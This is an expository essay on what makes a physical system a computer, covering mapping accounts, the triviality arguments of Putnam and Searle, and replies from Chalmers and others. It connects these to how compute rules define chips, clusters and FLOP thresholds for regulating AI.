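# What makes a physical system a computer, and whether practical criteria can define computing hardware for compute rules

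## The question and the ideas it needs

Physical computation occurs when an object such as a calculator or a laptop carries out a computation. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have argued for decades about what it takes for an object to do this, and which objects do. Governments now face a related question when they write compute rules, meaning laws, export controls and draft treaties that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. Drafters have to decide which machines count and how much computing brings a machine under the rule.

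Nearly everyone would say that a pocket calculator and a data centre (a building full of networked computers) compute, that a rock doesn't, and that the data centre can compute vastly more than the calculator. People act on these judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that buyers pay more for a more powerful device, and that anyone sold an ordinary rock as a computer should probably get a refund. What do the calculator and the data centre have that the rock lacks?

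A computer can't be defined by its materials alone. When the computer pioneer Arthur Samuel introduced computers to engineers in 1953, he described their parts as magnetic cores and vacuum tubes. Rapaport noted in *What is a Computer?* (2018) that a definition in those terms would soon have gone out of date. He surveyed dictionaries and early definitions and found that they commonly describe a computer by what it does: it takes input, processes it according to instructions and puts out a result. This description fits a laptop, but it leaves open what distinguishes a computer from a stomach, which also takes something in, works on it and puts something out.

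Philosophers usually test an account of computation against clear cases. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, classes laptops and smartphones as computing systems and stomachs, hurricanes and rocks as non-computing ones, and adopts the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's requirement that a good account classify such cases correctly. He also warns that the choice of cases largely determines the resulting account. He counts nervous systems as computing systems from the start, and concedes that some readers will think this prejudges the matter. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, ask about harder cases, including a protein as it folds, a dog catching a stick and a stone on the floor. On the loosest account of computation, even the stone counts as computing.

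### Abstract and physical computation

Mathematicians had a precise theory of computation before electronic computers existed. In the 1930s Alan Turing described an imaginary device, the Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite list of instructions. He showed that a single universal machine can imitate any other if its tape also holds a description of that machine. A laptop would be universal in this sense if its memory were unlimited.

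A finite automaton is simpler. It is an abstract machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving from one to the next. Minea's university lecture *Deterministic Finite Automata* (2019) introduces automata as "the simplest computers" and gives the example of a switch with a start button and a stop button. The switch has two states, off and on. Its rule must cover every pairing of state and button, including pressing stop when the switch is already off.

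A Turing machine is defined without reference to silicon or voltage. Some philosophers take it to be an abstract object, like a number, and others take it to be a kind of description, but either way we need to explain what makes it true that a physical object, such as a calculator, carries out a piece of mathematics. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out, and the problem of implementation is to say what that relation is. Horsman and colleagues remark that it can't be cause and effect, because abstract objects don't cause anything. A full solution would also let us identify which computation a system performs, since a calculator is computing whether it adds or divides.

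### States, mappings, encoding and decoding

A bedside lamp with a push-button switch is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Each press turns the lamp on if it was off, and off if it was on. Someone can use the lamp to check whether a string of binary digits, such as 1011, contains an odd number of 1s. Engineers use this check, known as parity, to catch errors in transmitted data. She starts with the lamp off and reads the string from left to right, pressing the button at each 1 and doing nothing at each 0. If the lamp is on at the end, the number of 1s is odd.

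| Digit | What she does | Lamp afterwards | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | nothing | dark | Even |
| 1 | presses | lit | Odd |
| 0 | waits | lit | Odd |
| 1 | presses | dark | Even |
| 1 | presses | lit | Odd |

The lamp ends up lit, and 1011 does contain an odd number of 1s.

The abstract computation here is a finite automaton with two states, Even and Odd, that changes state on a 1 and stays in the same state on a 0. A state is a condition a system can be in at a given moment. The lamp has far more states than the automaton because the metal contact inside the switch can have any of a continuum of positions and temperatures. A mapping, the rule that assigns physical states to the automaton's states, therefore has to group the lamp's states. It assigns all the lit states to Odd and all the dark states to Even.

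Encoding means setting a physical state to stand for an input, here by pressing the button for a 1. Decoding means reading a physical state as an output, here by taking a lit lamp to mean "odd". The user is the person or thing that sets the inputs and reads the outputs. It could be another machine that presses the button and detects the light.

Electronic arithmetic works the same way. In an example from Horsman and colleagues, a digital computer adds the binary numbers 01 and 10 (one and two). Its designers chose a high voltage to represent 1 and a low voltage to represent 0. The two numbers are entered as voltages in two parts of the hardware, the circuit changes the voltages, and the user reads the final voltages as 11, or three. The machine is useful because the user doesn't need to know the answer beforehand. Decoding doesn't have to be the reverse of encoding. In one type of computer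 based on nuclear magnetic resonance, the user encodes the inputs in the phases and delays of radio pulses and decodes the output from the intensity of a spectrum.

With a different mapping, the same presses answer a different question. If the lamp's user takes a dark lamp to mean "yes", the question becomes whether the number of 1s is even. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) gives the standard electronic example, a circuit whose output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. The circuit computes the logical function AND if 5 volts means "true", and OR if 0 volts means "true". *From Maps to Metabolism* concludes that what a system computes always depends on an observer's mapping. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) defends the opposite view, arguing that observers may interpret the states as they like, but which states affect which later states is a fact about the system's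 own organisation.

With manufactured hardware, somebody chose a mapping in advance. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, use the term "constructed computers" for devices that people design and build around a known mapping. They contrast these with cells, brains and insect colonies, where a scientist has to infer a mapping or impose one. They admit that the distinction is not sharp, since an engineer might modify a natural turbulent flow to perform a chosen computation. Even a constructed computer performs other computations under other mappings.

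### Computing and being simulated

Meteorologists forecast the weather by running a model on a supercomputer. The supercomputer computes, but it doesn't follow that the weather does.

In a forecast, the equations represent the atmosphere, and the voltages in the supercomputer represent the numbers in the equations. According to Horsman and colleagues, a scientist starts from a physical thing and looks for an abstract description of it, while a computer user starts from an abstract problem and gets a physical thing to work it out. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) similarly contrasts systems that people have engineered to behave in a particular way with natural systems that they model. Meteorologists model the atmosphere and use the supercomputer.

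The word "computational" tends to hide the difference between using computers to study a system and saying that the system itself computes. Computational astrophysics is astrophysics done with computers, and Shagrir notes that nobody in the field describes planetary systems or atmospheres as computing. In computational neuroscience, researchers model the brain on computers and also commonly hold that the brain itself computes. *Computation in Context* (2024) separates models that ascribe computations to their targets from models that only rely on computational techniques.

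None of this proves that the weather does not compute. Some physicists hold that everything computes. The notebook entry *When Do Physical Systems Compute?* (2022) favors using the word liberally, but admits that it sounds odd to say the planets are computing their orbits. But the fact that a computer can simulate the weather is not enough to show that the weather computes.

### The units and objects of compute rules

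AI policy usually measures computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation: a whole number of limited length, multiplied by a power of a fixed base. In base ten, 3.14 would be 314 × 10⁻². Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one operation. The EU's AI Act defines the term slightly more broadly. The European Commission's *Article 3*, in its wording before the amendments of July 2026, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", where an assignment means storing a value.

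FLOP, which counts the total work in a job, is easily confused with FLOP/s, or operations per second, which measures the speed of hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) applies the total to a training run, the process of fitting an AI model to data, and the speed, which it writes as "FLOPS", to a piece of hardware or a cluster. A machine that performs 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 28 hours to perform 10²⁵, and a machine a thousand times slower takes a little over three years. Real hardware rarely sustains its top speed, so actual runs take longer. A rule about AI models needs FLOP, because the total shows how much work went into a given model, while a rule about hardware needs FLOP/s, because a machine's total depends on how long it runs.

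A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits. A compute rule needs the chip as a unit because chips are separate objects that factories make and officials can trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

An accelerator is a chip that performs certain kinds of calculation very fast, typically by doing many at once, while the central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer handles general tasks. A rule needs this category to cover AI hardware without also covering every laptop. The looser term "AI chip" refers to any chip suited to training or running AI models, and its boundaries are disputed. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only AI accelerators. They exclude CPUs and consumer graphics processing units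 (GPUs), the chips that draw images in gaming computers, and leave open whether someone could use the excluded chips to break an agreement.

A cluster is a set of chips that a rule counts as one installation. Rules need this concept because a developer could otherwise get around any limit on individual chips by connecting more of them.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, or of computing speed, above which a rule applies. Rules need one because so many everyday devices compute a little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. The EU's AI Act uses a total, 10²⁵ FLOP of training, which *Beyond Training* (2026) lists as in force. The now-defunct US Executive Order 14110 used a speed for clusters, 10²⁰ operations per second, as *Hardware-Level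 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes. Koopmanschap and Barten define a threshold more strictly, as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Legislators can choose the number in a decision rule, but not the amount of computing that suffices for a dangerous AI system, which may fall as methods improve.

### Three separate questions

Whether a thing computes, how much it can compute, and whether a rule should cover it are separate questions that are easy to confuse. The bedside lamp arguably computes parity, but it holds only one bit, and nobody wants to regulate it.

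Philosophers have worked mostly on whether a thing computes. Their answers don't provide a unit for measuring how much it computes. An account can distinguish a calculator from a rock without ranking a data centre above a calculator.

Measuring how much a system can compute requires first choosing what to count. A chip that handles only whole numbers performs no floating-point operations, however many calculations it does. Capacity also matters separately from current use. An accelerator in a shipping crate computes nothing, but export officials care about it because of what it will compute once it is plugged in.

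Whether a rule should cover a thing depends on what the rule is for. If two clusters have the same chips and speed, but one forecasts the weather and the other trains an AI model, a government might have good reason to inspect only the second. But it may not be able to tell them apart from outside. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats setting a threshold as normally a compromise between what ought to be scrutinized and what can be measured.

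## Why matching states alone makes a rock a computer

The loosest account of computation keeps the mapping from the bedside-lamp example and drops the rest. Nobody has to encode an input, decode an output or want an answer. Philosophers call it the simple mapping account, a name that comes from Peter Godfrey-Smith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the view itself to papers that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in the 1960s. On this account, a physical system performs a computation just in case it meets two conditions:

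1. There is a mapping from the system's physical states, or from groups of them, to the states of the computation.
2. If the computation's rule leads from state X to state Y, then whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to X, it goes next into one that maps to Y.

The lamp meets both, since each press moves it from one group of states to the other, just as a 1 moves the automaton.

Condition 2 is weaker than it looks because it covers only what the system actually does. It is a material conditional, an if-then statement that is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. For example, "If anyone drops this lamp, it plays the national anthem" counts as true of any lamp that nobody ever drops. A system can therefore meet condition 2 because the situations in which it would fail never occur.

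### The warming rock

A rock lies in the sun early in the morning and warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. A NOT gate is a circuit that turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. If an engineer feeds the gate's output back in as its input, it alternates between 0 and 1 for as long as it runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy matches the rock to the gate like this:

| Rock's temperature | T | T+1 | T+2 | T+3 |
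|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the gate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every temperature maps to a computational state, so condition 1 holds. Each change of temperature took the rock from a "0" temperature to a "1" temperature or back, so condition 2 holds. On the simple mapping account, the rock implemented a NOT gate with feedback that morning.

The same rock can also implement computations other than a NOT gate. If we map T to green, T+1 to amber, T+2 to red and T+3 to green again, it implements the controller of a simple traffic light. The account has no rule against grouping T and T+3 together without the temperatures between them.

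The trick works because the rock never returns to an earlier temperature. Repeated states would limit the possible mappings. For example, a toy that flips back and forth between exactly two physical states, p and q, can't be mapped to the traffic light, because its third state is p again and p would have to stand for both green and red.

### Putnam's construction

Putnam turned this into a general proof. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary open system, meaning one its surroundings can affect, implements every finite automaton. He was arguing against the theory that having a mind means implementing the right automaton. If every rock implements that automaton, either rocks have minds or the theory is wrong. Chalmers quotes the proof at length in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) to rebut it.

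The proof starts from the premise that an ordinary physical system is never in exactly the same total state twice. A total state is the system's physical condition in every detail, so a rock that feels equally warm at noon and at 12:05 will still have changed in some way. Putnam's reason is that gravitational and electromagnetic signals from some natural clock reach every such system and leave it slightly different at each moment. Chalmers accepts the premise. He notes that signals from several sources might cancel out, but thinks the result would still be strong if it covered only systems that never repeat a total state.

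We can map a rock's states between 12:00 and 12:07 to those of an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, running ABABABA over seven steps. We first divide the seven minutes into one-minute intervals. The collection s₁ contains every total state the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01. The collection s₂ contains those from the next minute, and so on up to s₇. Because the rock never repeats a total state, no total state belongs to two collections. We then merge s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ into one group, a, and s₂, s₄ and s₆ into another, b, and map a to A and b to B.

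| Minute beginning | Collection of total states | Group | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | a | A |
| 12:01 | s₂ | b | B |
| 12:02 | s₃ | a | A |
| 12:03 | s₄ | b | B |
| 12:04 | s₅ | a | A |
| 12:05 | s₆ | b | B |
| 12:06 | s₇ | a | A |

The rock has now gone through the automaton's whole run. For a different automaton, only the grouping changes. We list the state at each step of that automaton's run, assign one interval to each step, and group the intervals assigned to the same state. The run can be as long as we like, because the construction doesn't limit how finely we can divide the seven minutes.

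A natural objection is that a isn't a real state, since its members may have nothing in common except that they occurred in the right minutes. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings that would support this objection. Other critics complain that Putnam's states change with time. Chalmers thinks they misread the proof, because Putnam uses times to pick out the members of a, but a total state that belongs to a belongs to it whenever it occurs. Chalmers himself objects that the mapping fits what the rock happened to do and not what it would have done in other conditions, and this objection leads to a stricter account of computation.

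### Adding inputs and outputs

The automaton that runs ABABABA takes no input and gives no output. Chalmers points out that computation theorists rarely use such automata, because their structure is trivial. From any starting state, the automaton can only follow a fixed sequence of states that ends in a loop. The lamp's automaton can branch, because its next state depends on the next digit.

Putnam accepted that inputs and outputs restrict the mapping. We can group a rock's internal states however we like, but our purposes limit what can count as an input or an output. To implement a pocket calculator, a system needs parts that can serve as keys and a display, and the display must respond correctly to the keys. A rock has no such parts. Putnam therefore made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, which is that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton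 that has those inputs and outputs.

This weaker result is still surprising. Chalmers compares two automata that both accept whole numbers. One outputs zero whatever it receives. The other exhaustively tests whether the number is prime, but outputs zero at every step of the test and whatever the result. Nobody could tell the two apart from outside. If Putnam is right, a device that does nothing but output zero also carries out the primality test, along with infinitely many other procedures that end in zero.

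So inputs and outputs distinguish the rock from the calculator, but they don't distinguish a device that works out an answer from one that does almost nothing. Compute rules need both distinctions because a FLOP count measures internal steps, and under Putnam's weaker result, whoever drew the mapping could choose the number of steps between input and output.

### Hinckfuss's pail and Searle's wall

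Before Putnam's proof, Ian Hinckfuss proposed a less exact example, a pail of water, which William Lycan first discussed in print in 1981. The pail contains so many microscopic processes that some of them might, by chance, match the program of a human mind for a short while. Hinckfuss meant this as a counterexample to the view that the mind is the brain's software. His example relies on chance, whereas Putnam's method produces a match every time.

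John Searle attacked the related view that the brain is a digital computer. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. If the wall is big enough, he added, it is running every program. He gave no construction to show this. He relied on a general argument about symbols, which runs roughly as follows:

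1. On the standard textbook definition, computation is the manipulation of symbols, such as 0s and 1s.
2. Every symbol has some physical form, but no physical property makes a thing a symbol, or makes two things the same symbol.
3. So people don't discover computation in a physical system. They assign it, by treating some of the system's states as symbols.
4. So nobody could discover that a brain, or anything else, is a digital computer in itself.

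Searle supports premise 2 by comparing computers with carburettors. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, which limits what it can be made of. By contrast, Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested that trained pigeons could carry out a computation by pecking, and Ned Block had described logic gates made from cats, mice and cheese. Searle reasons that if a pigeon and a voltage can both be a 1, then being a 1 is not a physical property.

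One way to resist is to describe only distinct physical states and the transitions between them, rather than symbols, since these exist whether or not anyone observes them. Searle anticipates this and replies that a physical state is a computational state only once someone has assigned it a role. But that is close to repeating step 3, and Chalmers, who thinks implementation is perfectly objective, would not accept it.

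The example of the wall tends to conflate the claim that a computational description depends on an observer with the claim that any description is as good as any other, so that the wall runs WordStar as truly as a desktop computer does. One can accept the first claim and reject the second. A user can read the AND circuit as computing OR by swapping what its voltages mean, but no such swap turns it into a parity checker. The circuit's output is high for one of the four input combinations and low for the other three, while parity requires two of each. As long as each voltage keeps its meaning from one use to the next, the user has only a limited choice of descriptions.

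Searle thinks that a tighter definition of computation could probably avoid the result that everything runs every program, but he insists that computation would still depend on an observer. He also writes that some physical systems lend themselves to computational use much better than others, which is why people build them. He compares computers to chairs, since someone might find a natural object shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for people who regard or use it as one. Chalmers accepts a weak form of observer-dependence. He says that most systems implement several automata and an observer chooses which one to talk about, but that whether a system implements a given automaton is an objective matter. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, holds that computers do literally compute, but only because somebody has assigned labels to their internal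 states.

A government could still write rules for computers if what counts as a computer depended on an observer. It can set fire-safety standards for chairs even if Searle is right that nothing is a chair apart from what people do with it. Rules for computers would run into trouble if every description of a physical system were as good as every other.

### Copeland's reply

Copeland (1996), in *What is computation?*, treats computing as a relation between an object and a formal specification of a machine and its program, and tries to separate the standard cases of this relation from the nonstandard ones. Scheutz (1998), in *Do Walls Compute After All?*, explains how Copeland turns Searle's claim that a wall runs WordStar into a theorem. In this reconstruction, someone runs WordStar on a real computer and records at every step the contents of its registers, the small stores where a processor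 holds the values it is working on. She then picks out parts of the wall to stand for the registers and labels the states of those parts, interval by interval, so that they agree with the record and the wall runs WordStar under these labels.

Copeland objects that the real computer did all the computing. The labels come after the fact, cover only the recorded period, and don't show what the wall would have done if someone had pressed a different key. He therefore counts a mapping as honest only if it was not constructed after the fact and it supports claims about how the system would have behaved in other circumstances.

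The lamp's mapping passes the test about timing because its user decides that a lit lamp means "odd" before she sees the string, so she can learn the string's parity from the lamp. Someone could also make a rock "check" the string 1011 by mapping five successive intervals of its history to Even, Odd, Odd, Even and Odd, but he would have to work out the parity himself first, and his mapping would be useless for the next string.

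This is a good explanation of why nobody uses rocks as computers. It is less clear that it shows that rocks don't compute. Whether a mapping came before or after the fact depends on how somebody found it, and the simple mapping account requires only that the mapping exist. Someone who hit on Putnam's grouping by luck at 11:59 would have had it in advance, and the rock would have been no different. Copeland's other condition, about how the system would have behaved otherwise, has to do the rest of the work. (Computer scientists have taken another route with the similar case of a waterfall that plays chess, by asking how much work the mapping itself requires.)

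Scheutz thinks that Copeland's two conditions are too weak, even together. He treats an object's boundary as the place where inputs arrive and its interior as its internal states. He then labels both, interval by interval, so that the labels follow the automaton's table. He argues that walls can satisfy both conditions this way. He concludes that nobody had yet produced an adequate account of implementation, not that Searle was right.

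Scheutz also accuses both Searle and Copeland of ignoring the difference between a program that an object *could* run and one that it *is* running. The objection that a mapping covers only one stretch of time is strong if the question is what the wall could run, but much weaker if the question is what the wall was doing between 12:00 and 12:07.

### Schweizer's defence

Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, accepts that people can interpret almost any object as carrying out a vast range of computations, and regards this as an advantage of the account rather than a problem to fix. Computer scientists describe parking-ticket dispensers and traffic-light controllers as finite automata whenever the description is useful, without asking what the designers intended or how the devices work inside. Schweizer compares this freedom with set theory, where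 any physical object can belong to a limitless number of sets and nobody considers this a defect.

For Schweizer, a desktop computer differs from a stone in how much we gain by describing it as a computer. Treating the desktop as a computer lets us predict what it will do next far better than treating it as a lump of matter, but we gain very little by treating the stone that way. Schweizer calls treating a system as a computer taking a "computational stance", after Daniel Dennett's view that we attribute beliefs to a system because doing so helps us predict it. He argues that there is no deeper fact about whether a system really computes. He adds that nobody thinks the simple mapping account threatens electrical engineering.

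Schweizer is surely right about the engineers, but that may be because they don't rely on the simple mapping account. An engineer who orders a chip specifies what it must do whenever someone applies certain voltages to its pins, which is far more than a match between states. Schweizer's defence also relies on usefulness to distinguish computers from stones, and he holds that the standard of usefulness varies with people's purposes. A regulator could write one such standard into a rule, which would then cover things that people find it useful to treat as computers, but the mapping account would have played no part in identifying them.

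### If the argument stands

Unlimited pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system performs every computation, or at least that every sufficiently complex system performs a very large number of different ones. If it is true, saying that an object computes doesn't distinguish it from any other object. An export control on devices that compute would cover rocks, and naming a particular kind of computation wouldn't narrow the rule, because rocks would perform that kind too.

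A compute threshold wouldn't help either, because whoever draws the mapping could give a rock any speed they wanted. Suppose we have a one-second record of a cluster fast enough to have fallen under Executive Order 14110. We can divide one second of the rock's history into as many intervals as the record has steps and match them up by Putnam's method. The rock then meets the threshold. If we match it instead to a one-second record of a cluster twice as fast, the rock's speed doubles.

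In computer science, some machines can compute more functions than others, and some algorithms reach the same result more efficiently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these differences would also mean nothing for physical devices if any object could implement any machine. The problem is especially awkward for researchers in unconventional computing, who try to compute with unusual physical systems. *A Perspective on Putnam’s Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) treats Putnam's theorem as a fundamental challenge to that field. In response, it proposes focusing on the practical use of a system and looking for the automaton that the system "naturally implements".

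Limited pancomputationalism is a much smaller problem for compute rules. On this view every physical system computes, but each performs only some computations, and which ones is a matter of fact. A rock and a data centre would both compute, but drafters could still distinguish them by naming the computations a rule covers. They would then need a way to establish which computations a given machine performs, and matching states can't provide one.

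## Restrictions based on causes, structure and function

Under the simple mapping account, a rock can run any program because the mapping only has to match what the rock actually did. Philosophers who want computing to be a fact about the object itself usually keep the mapping and add conditions. The mildest conditions concern what the object would have done in other circumstances, and the strictest concern what the object is for.

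### What the system would have done

A counterfactual condition extends condition 2 of the simple mapping account to situations that never arose. If the computation's rule leads from X to Y, then had the system been in any state that maps to X, however it got there, its next state would have mapped to Y.

The warming rock fails this test because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a rock at temperature T may or may not go on to T+1, depending on whether it is morning or evening. The rock therefore never implemented a NOT gate. The bedside lamp passes because pressing its switch at any time would have changed it from dark to lit or from lit to dark.

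Chalmers finds that Putnam's construction fails the test in two ways. The rock passed from group a to group b in the surroundings of those seven minutes, but slightly different surroundings might have pushed it into a state that belongs to neither group. The mapping also ignores any part of the automaton's rule that the run didn't use. If state C leads to state D under the rule, but the run never reached C, the mapping assigns nothing to C. Chalmers concludes that Putnam matched the rock to a trace, the series of states in a single run, rather than to the automaton. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, makes the same point with an adding machine, which must be able to give correct answers even to sums that nobody entered.

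Putnam tried to show that each of the rock's states determined the next, but his argument assumes that we know the rock's surroundings during the next interval as well as the current one. Chalmers replies that this comes close to assuming the result. Putnam also objected that counterfactuals are vague, because they depend on which imaginary situations we judge most similar to the real one. Chalmers answers that his condition requires state a to lead to state b in all circumstances, or nearly all, as a law of nature would, so it doesn't depend on judgments of similarity.

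Causal accounts require the state that maps to X to cause the state that maps to Y. Dispositional accounts require the system to have a disposition to make the change, as glass has a disposition to break. The Stanford Encyclopedia rules out the rock on both accounts because the sun causes the warming. This argument seems hasty. A laptop's circuits also change state only because a power supply drives them, and we could draw the boundary of the system around the rock and the sun together. The causal condition needs a principle for where a system ends, or anyone who claims the rock computes can redraw the boundary to include the cause.

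Others doubt that counterfactuals should matter at all. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives up Putnam's full conclusion and defends a weaker one, that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Suppose we block a connection that would have affected a machine only if its input had been different. The machine still does exactly what it would have done, and it is odd to think that the block could remove a conscious experience. The puzzle has less force for computing hardware, because a chip that could multiply only the numbers it happened to receive yesterday would be broken.

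### A rock with a wristwatch

Chalmers went on to show that a system needs only a clock and a dial to meet the counterfactual condition. The clock is a part that reliably passes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. The dial is a part with several settings that stays wherever someone sets it. Sprevak notes that a wristwatch inside the system could serve as the clock.

Suppose we strap a watch to the rock and put a pebble in one of two hollows on top. We can then map the rock to a traffic-light controller with a normal mode that cycles through Green, Amber and Red, and a fault mode in which a warning light alternates between Flash and Dark. The controller takes no input, so its starting state determines which mode it runs in.

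| Watch reading | Pebble in left hollow | Pebble in right hollow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | Flash |
| 2 | Amber | Dark |
| 3 | Red | Flash |
| 4 | Green | Dark |

If the pebble is in the left hollow, the rock runs through Green, Amber, Red and Green. If the pebble had been in the right hollow, the rock would have run through the fault mode instead. Any combination of reading and hollow would lead to one that maps to the correct next state, so the rock meets the counterfactual condition even for states that never occurred. It also meets the causal condition, because the watch's mechanism drives it from one reading to the next. The same method works for every automaton without inputs, provided the dial has enough settings and the clock never runs out of new states.

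The wristwatch can't implement the lamp's automaton because its next reading doesn't depend on the input, whereas the automaton has to go from Even to Odd on a 1 and stay at Even on a 0. Chalmers then replaces the clock with an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. For example, someone could thread a black bead onto a string for each 1 and a white bead for each 0. We map every string with an odd number of black beads to Odd and every other string to Even. Whatever beads are already on the string, adding a black one would move it to the other group and adding a white one would not. The string therefore implements the parity automaton's state changes, although anyone who wants to know the parity still has to count the black beads.

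A system with a dial and an input memory implements every automaton that has the same inputs and outputs. The device that outputs only zeros would implement the elaborate primality test once somebody attached these two parts. Chalmers finds this very counterintuitive but concedes that there seems to be no way to avoid it for automata of this kind.

### Separate parts for separate states

Chalmers attributes the problem to the automata, whose states have no internal structure. A state such as "even" is a single label, whereas the state of a real computer consists of the contents of many registers and memory cells. He therefore defines a combinatorial state automaton. Its state is a list of components, each with its own range of values, and its rule gives the next value of each component from the current values and inputs. To implement one, a system must have a distinct physical region for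 each component, and every combination of values and inputs must be one that, if it occurred, would cause the regions to take the next values the rule specifies.

A two-bit counter shows how this blocks the trick with the watch. The counter runs through 00, 01, 10 and 11 and repeats. Its right-hand bit flips at every step, and its left-hand bit flips only if the right-hand bit is 1. Suppose we give the rock two clocks, one for each bit, each repeatedly reading 1 to 4. On the left clock, 1 and 2 stand for 0, while 3 and 4 stand for 1. On the right clock, 1 and 3 stand for 0, while 2 and 4 stand for 1.

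| Step | Left clock | Right clock | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 01 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 11 |

The rock counts correctly as long as nobody touches it. But suppose someone had pushed the right clock ahead to 2 at the start while the left clock stayed at 1. The bits would have been 01, and a counter goes from 01 to 10. The clocks would instead have gone to 2 and 3, which stand for 00. The left clock can't respond to the right one because nothing connects them. In a real counter, the circuit that holds the left-hand bit receives a signal from the one that holds the right-hand bit.

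The warming rock has a single temperature, so it lacks the parts this mapping would need. Chalmers concludes that very few physical systems implement any given complex automaton of this kind. He thinks this also answers Searle, because the wall almost certainly lacks the causal organisation of WordStar.

These restrictions still allow one kind of false implementation. If each region of a system kept a complete record of the previous contents of all the regions, we could interpret the system as implementing any automaton. With three regions, the records would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. Such a system would soon outgrow the known universe, but Chalmers still wants to exclude it in principle. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each kind of transition, but leaves the details open.

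A more practical worry is that the account excludes systems that plainly compute. Many computers use virtual memory, which stores a value wherever there is free space and keeps a pointer to its location, so the value has no fixed region of its own. Chalmers proposes that the computer implements a more complicated automaton that includes the pointers, and that a purely mathematical relation connects this automaton to the original one.

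Sprevak mainly objects that Chalmers's account isn't general. Chalmers claims that we can redescribe any computing machine as a combinatorial state automaton. Sprevak accepts that the redescription would preserve inputs and outputs, but he argues that it loses the machine's method of computing. A Turing machine keeps its controlling head separate from the data on its tape, and to get from square 1 to square 15,000 the head has to step through every square in between. In Chalmers's version, head and tape become entries in one long list, and any entry may depend directly on any other. We could add labels to the list to restore the lost distinctions, but a quantum computer or an enzyme-based computer would need different labels. Sprevak also denies that the account ultimately blocks the triviality arguments.

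The lost distinctions matter for measuring hardware. A FLOP/s figure measures the output of a chip's arithmetic circuits and excludes its memory, but a bare list of components doesn't show which ones belong to the arithmetic circuits and which to the memory. The list can still help to show whether a chip has the structure its maker claims. An inspector would also need the chip's design to know which parts to count.

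### Similar states

The Stanford Encyclopedia draws from *Triviality arguments against functionalism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) the requirement that all physical states mapped to the same computational state be physically similar to one another. This restricts the step where Putnam merges intervals into groups. The warming rock's NOT gate fails the requirement because it groups T with T+2 but leaves out T+1, which is closer to each of them than they are to each other. The watch on the traffic-light rock also fails, because readings 1 and 4 both stand for Green but the readings between them don't.

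It is hard to say what counts as similar. A desktop computer may hold a 1 as an electric charge in a memory chip, as a magnetised patch on a disk and as a voltage on a wire. Sprevak notes that the states of an ordinary PC are often collections of different electrical signals in different places. These might count as similar because the rest of the machine responds to them alike, but similarity would then depend on what the states cause, and the requirement would add little to the causal condition. The bead strings raise the opposite problem, because all the strings in the Odd group do have something physical in common, an odd number of black beads.

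Godfrey-Smith suggests combining his requirement that the mapping must group similar states with Chalmers's conditions that the parts must occupy separate regions and influence one another correctly. The combination is stricter than either alone.

### The computations a rock still performs

A rock still computes under this combination of restrictions. It will be hot after an hour on a hot stove and cold after an hour in a bucket of cold water. It therefore implements an automaton with two states, Hot and Cold, and two inputs, Stove and Water, whose next state depends only on the latest input. The inputs cause the changes, and the rock would behave this way whatever state it started in. The hot states resemble one another, as do the cold ones, and the automaton needs only one region because it has only one component.

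The example generalises because every physical system has some reliable causal structure, and these accounts treat a computation as a causal structure that matches an automaton. Chalmers accepts this consequence, saying that every system implements a trivial one-state automaton and that most implement a two-state one. This view is called limited pancomputationalism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia lists Scheutz as another supporter.

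Critics object that saying rocks and hurricanes compute in the same sense as laptops undervalues computer science, where building a machine that computes reliably takes difficult technical work. If they do compute in the same sense, the claim that the brain computes also tells us very little about the brain. Supporters can reply that the interesting claim is about which computation a system performs, since a laptop can run a spreadsheet and a rock can't, even if both compute.

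Another objection to limited pancomputationalism is that it seems to attribute many computations to the same system. Scientists can model a galaxy with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update according to the states of their neighbours. They can choose different cell sizes and time steps, and the galaxy seems to fit all of the resulting models at once. Limited pancomputationalists must either accept that the galaxy performs indefinitely many computations or find a reason to prefer one description. Some look for that reason in a fundamental level of physics, where a single most accurate description would identify the computation.

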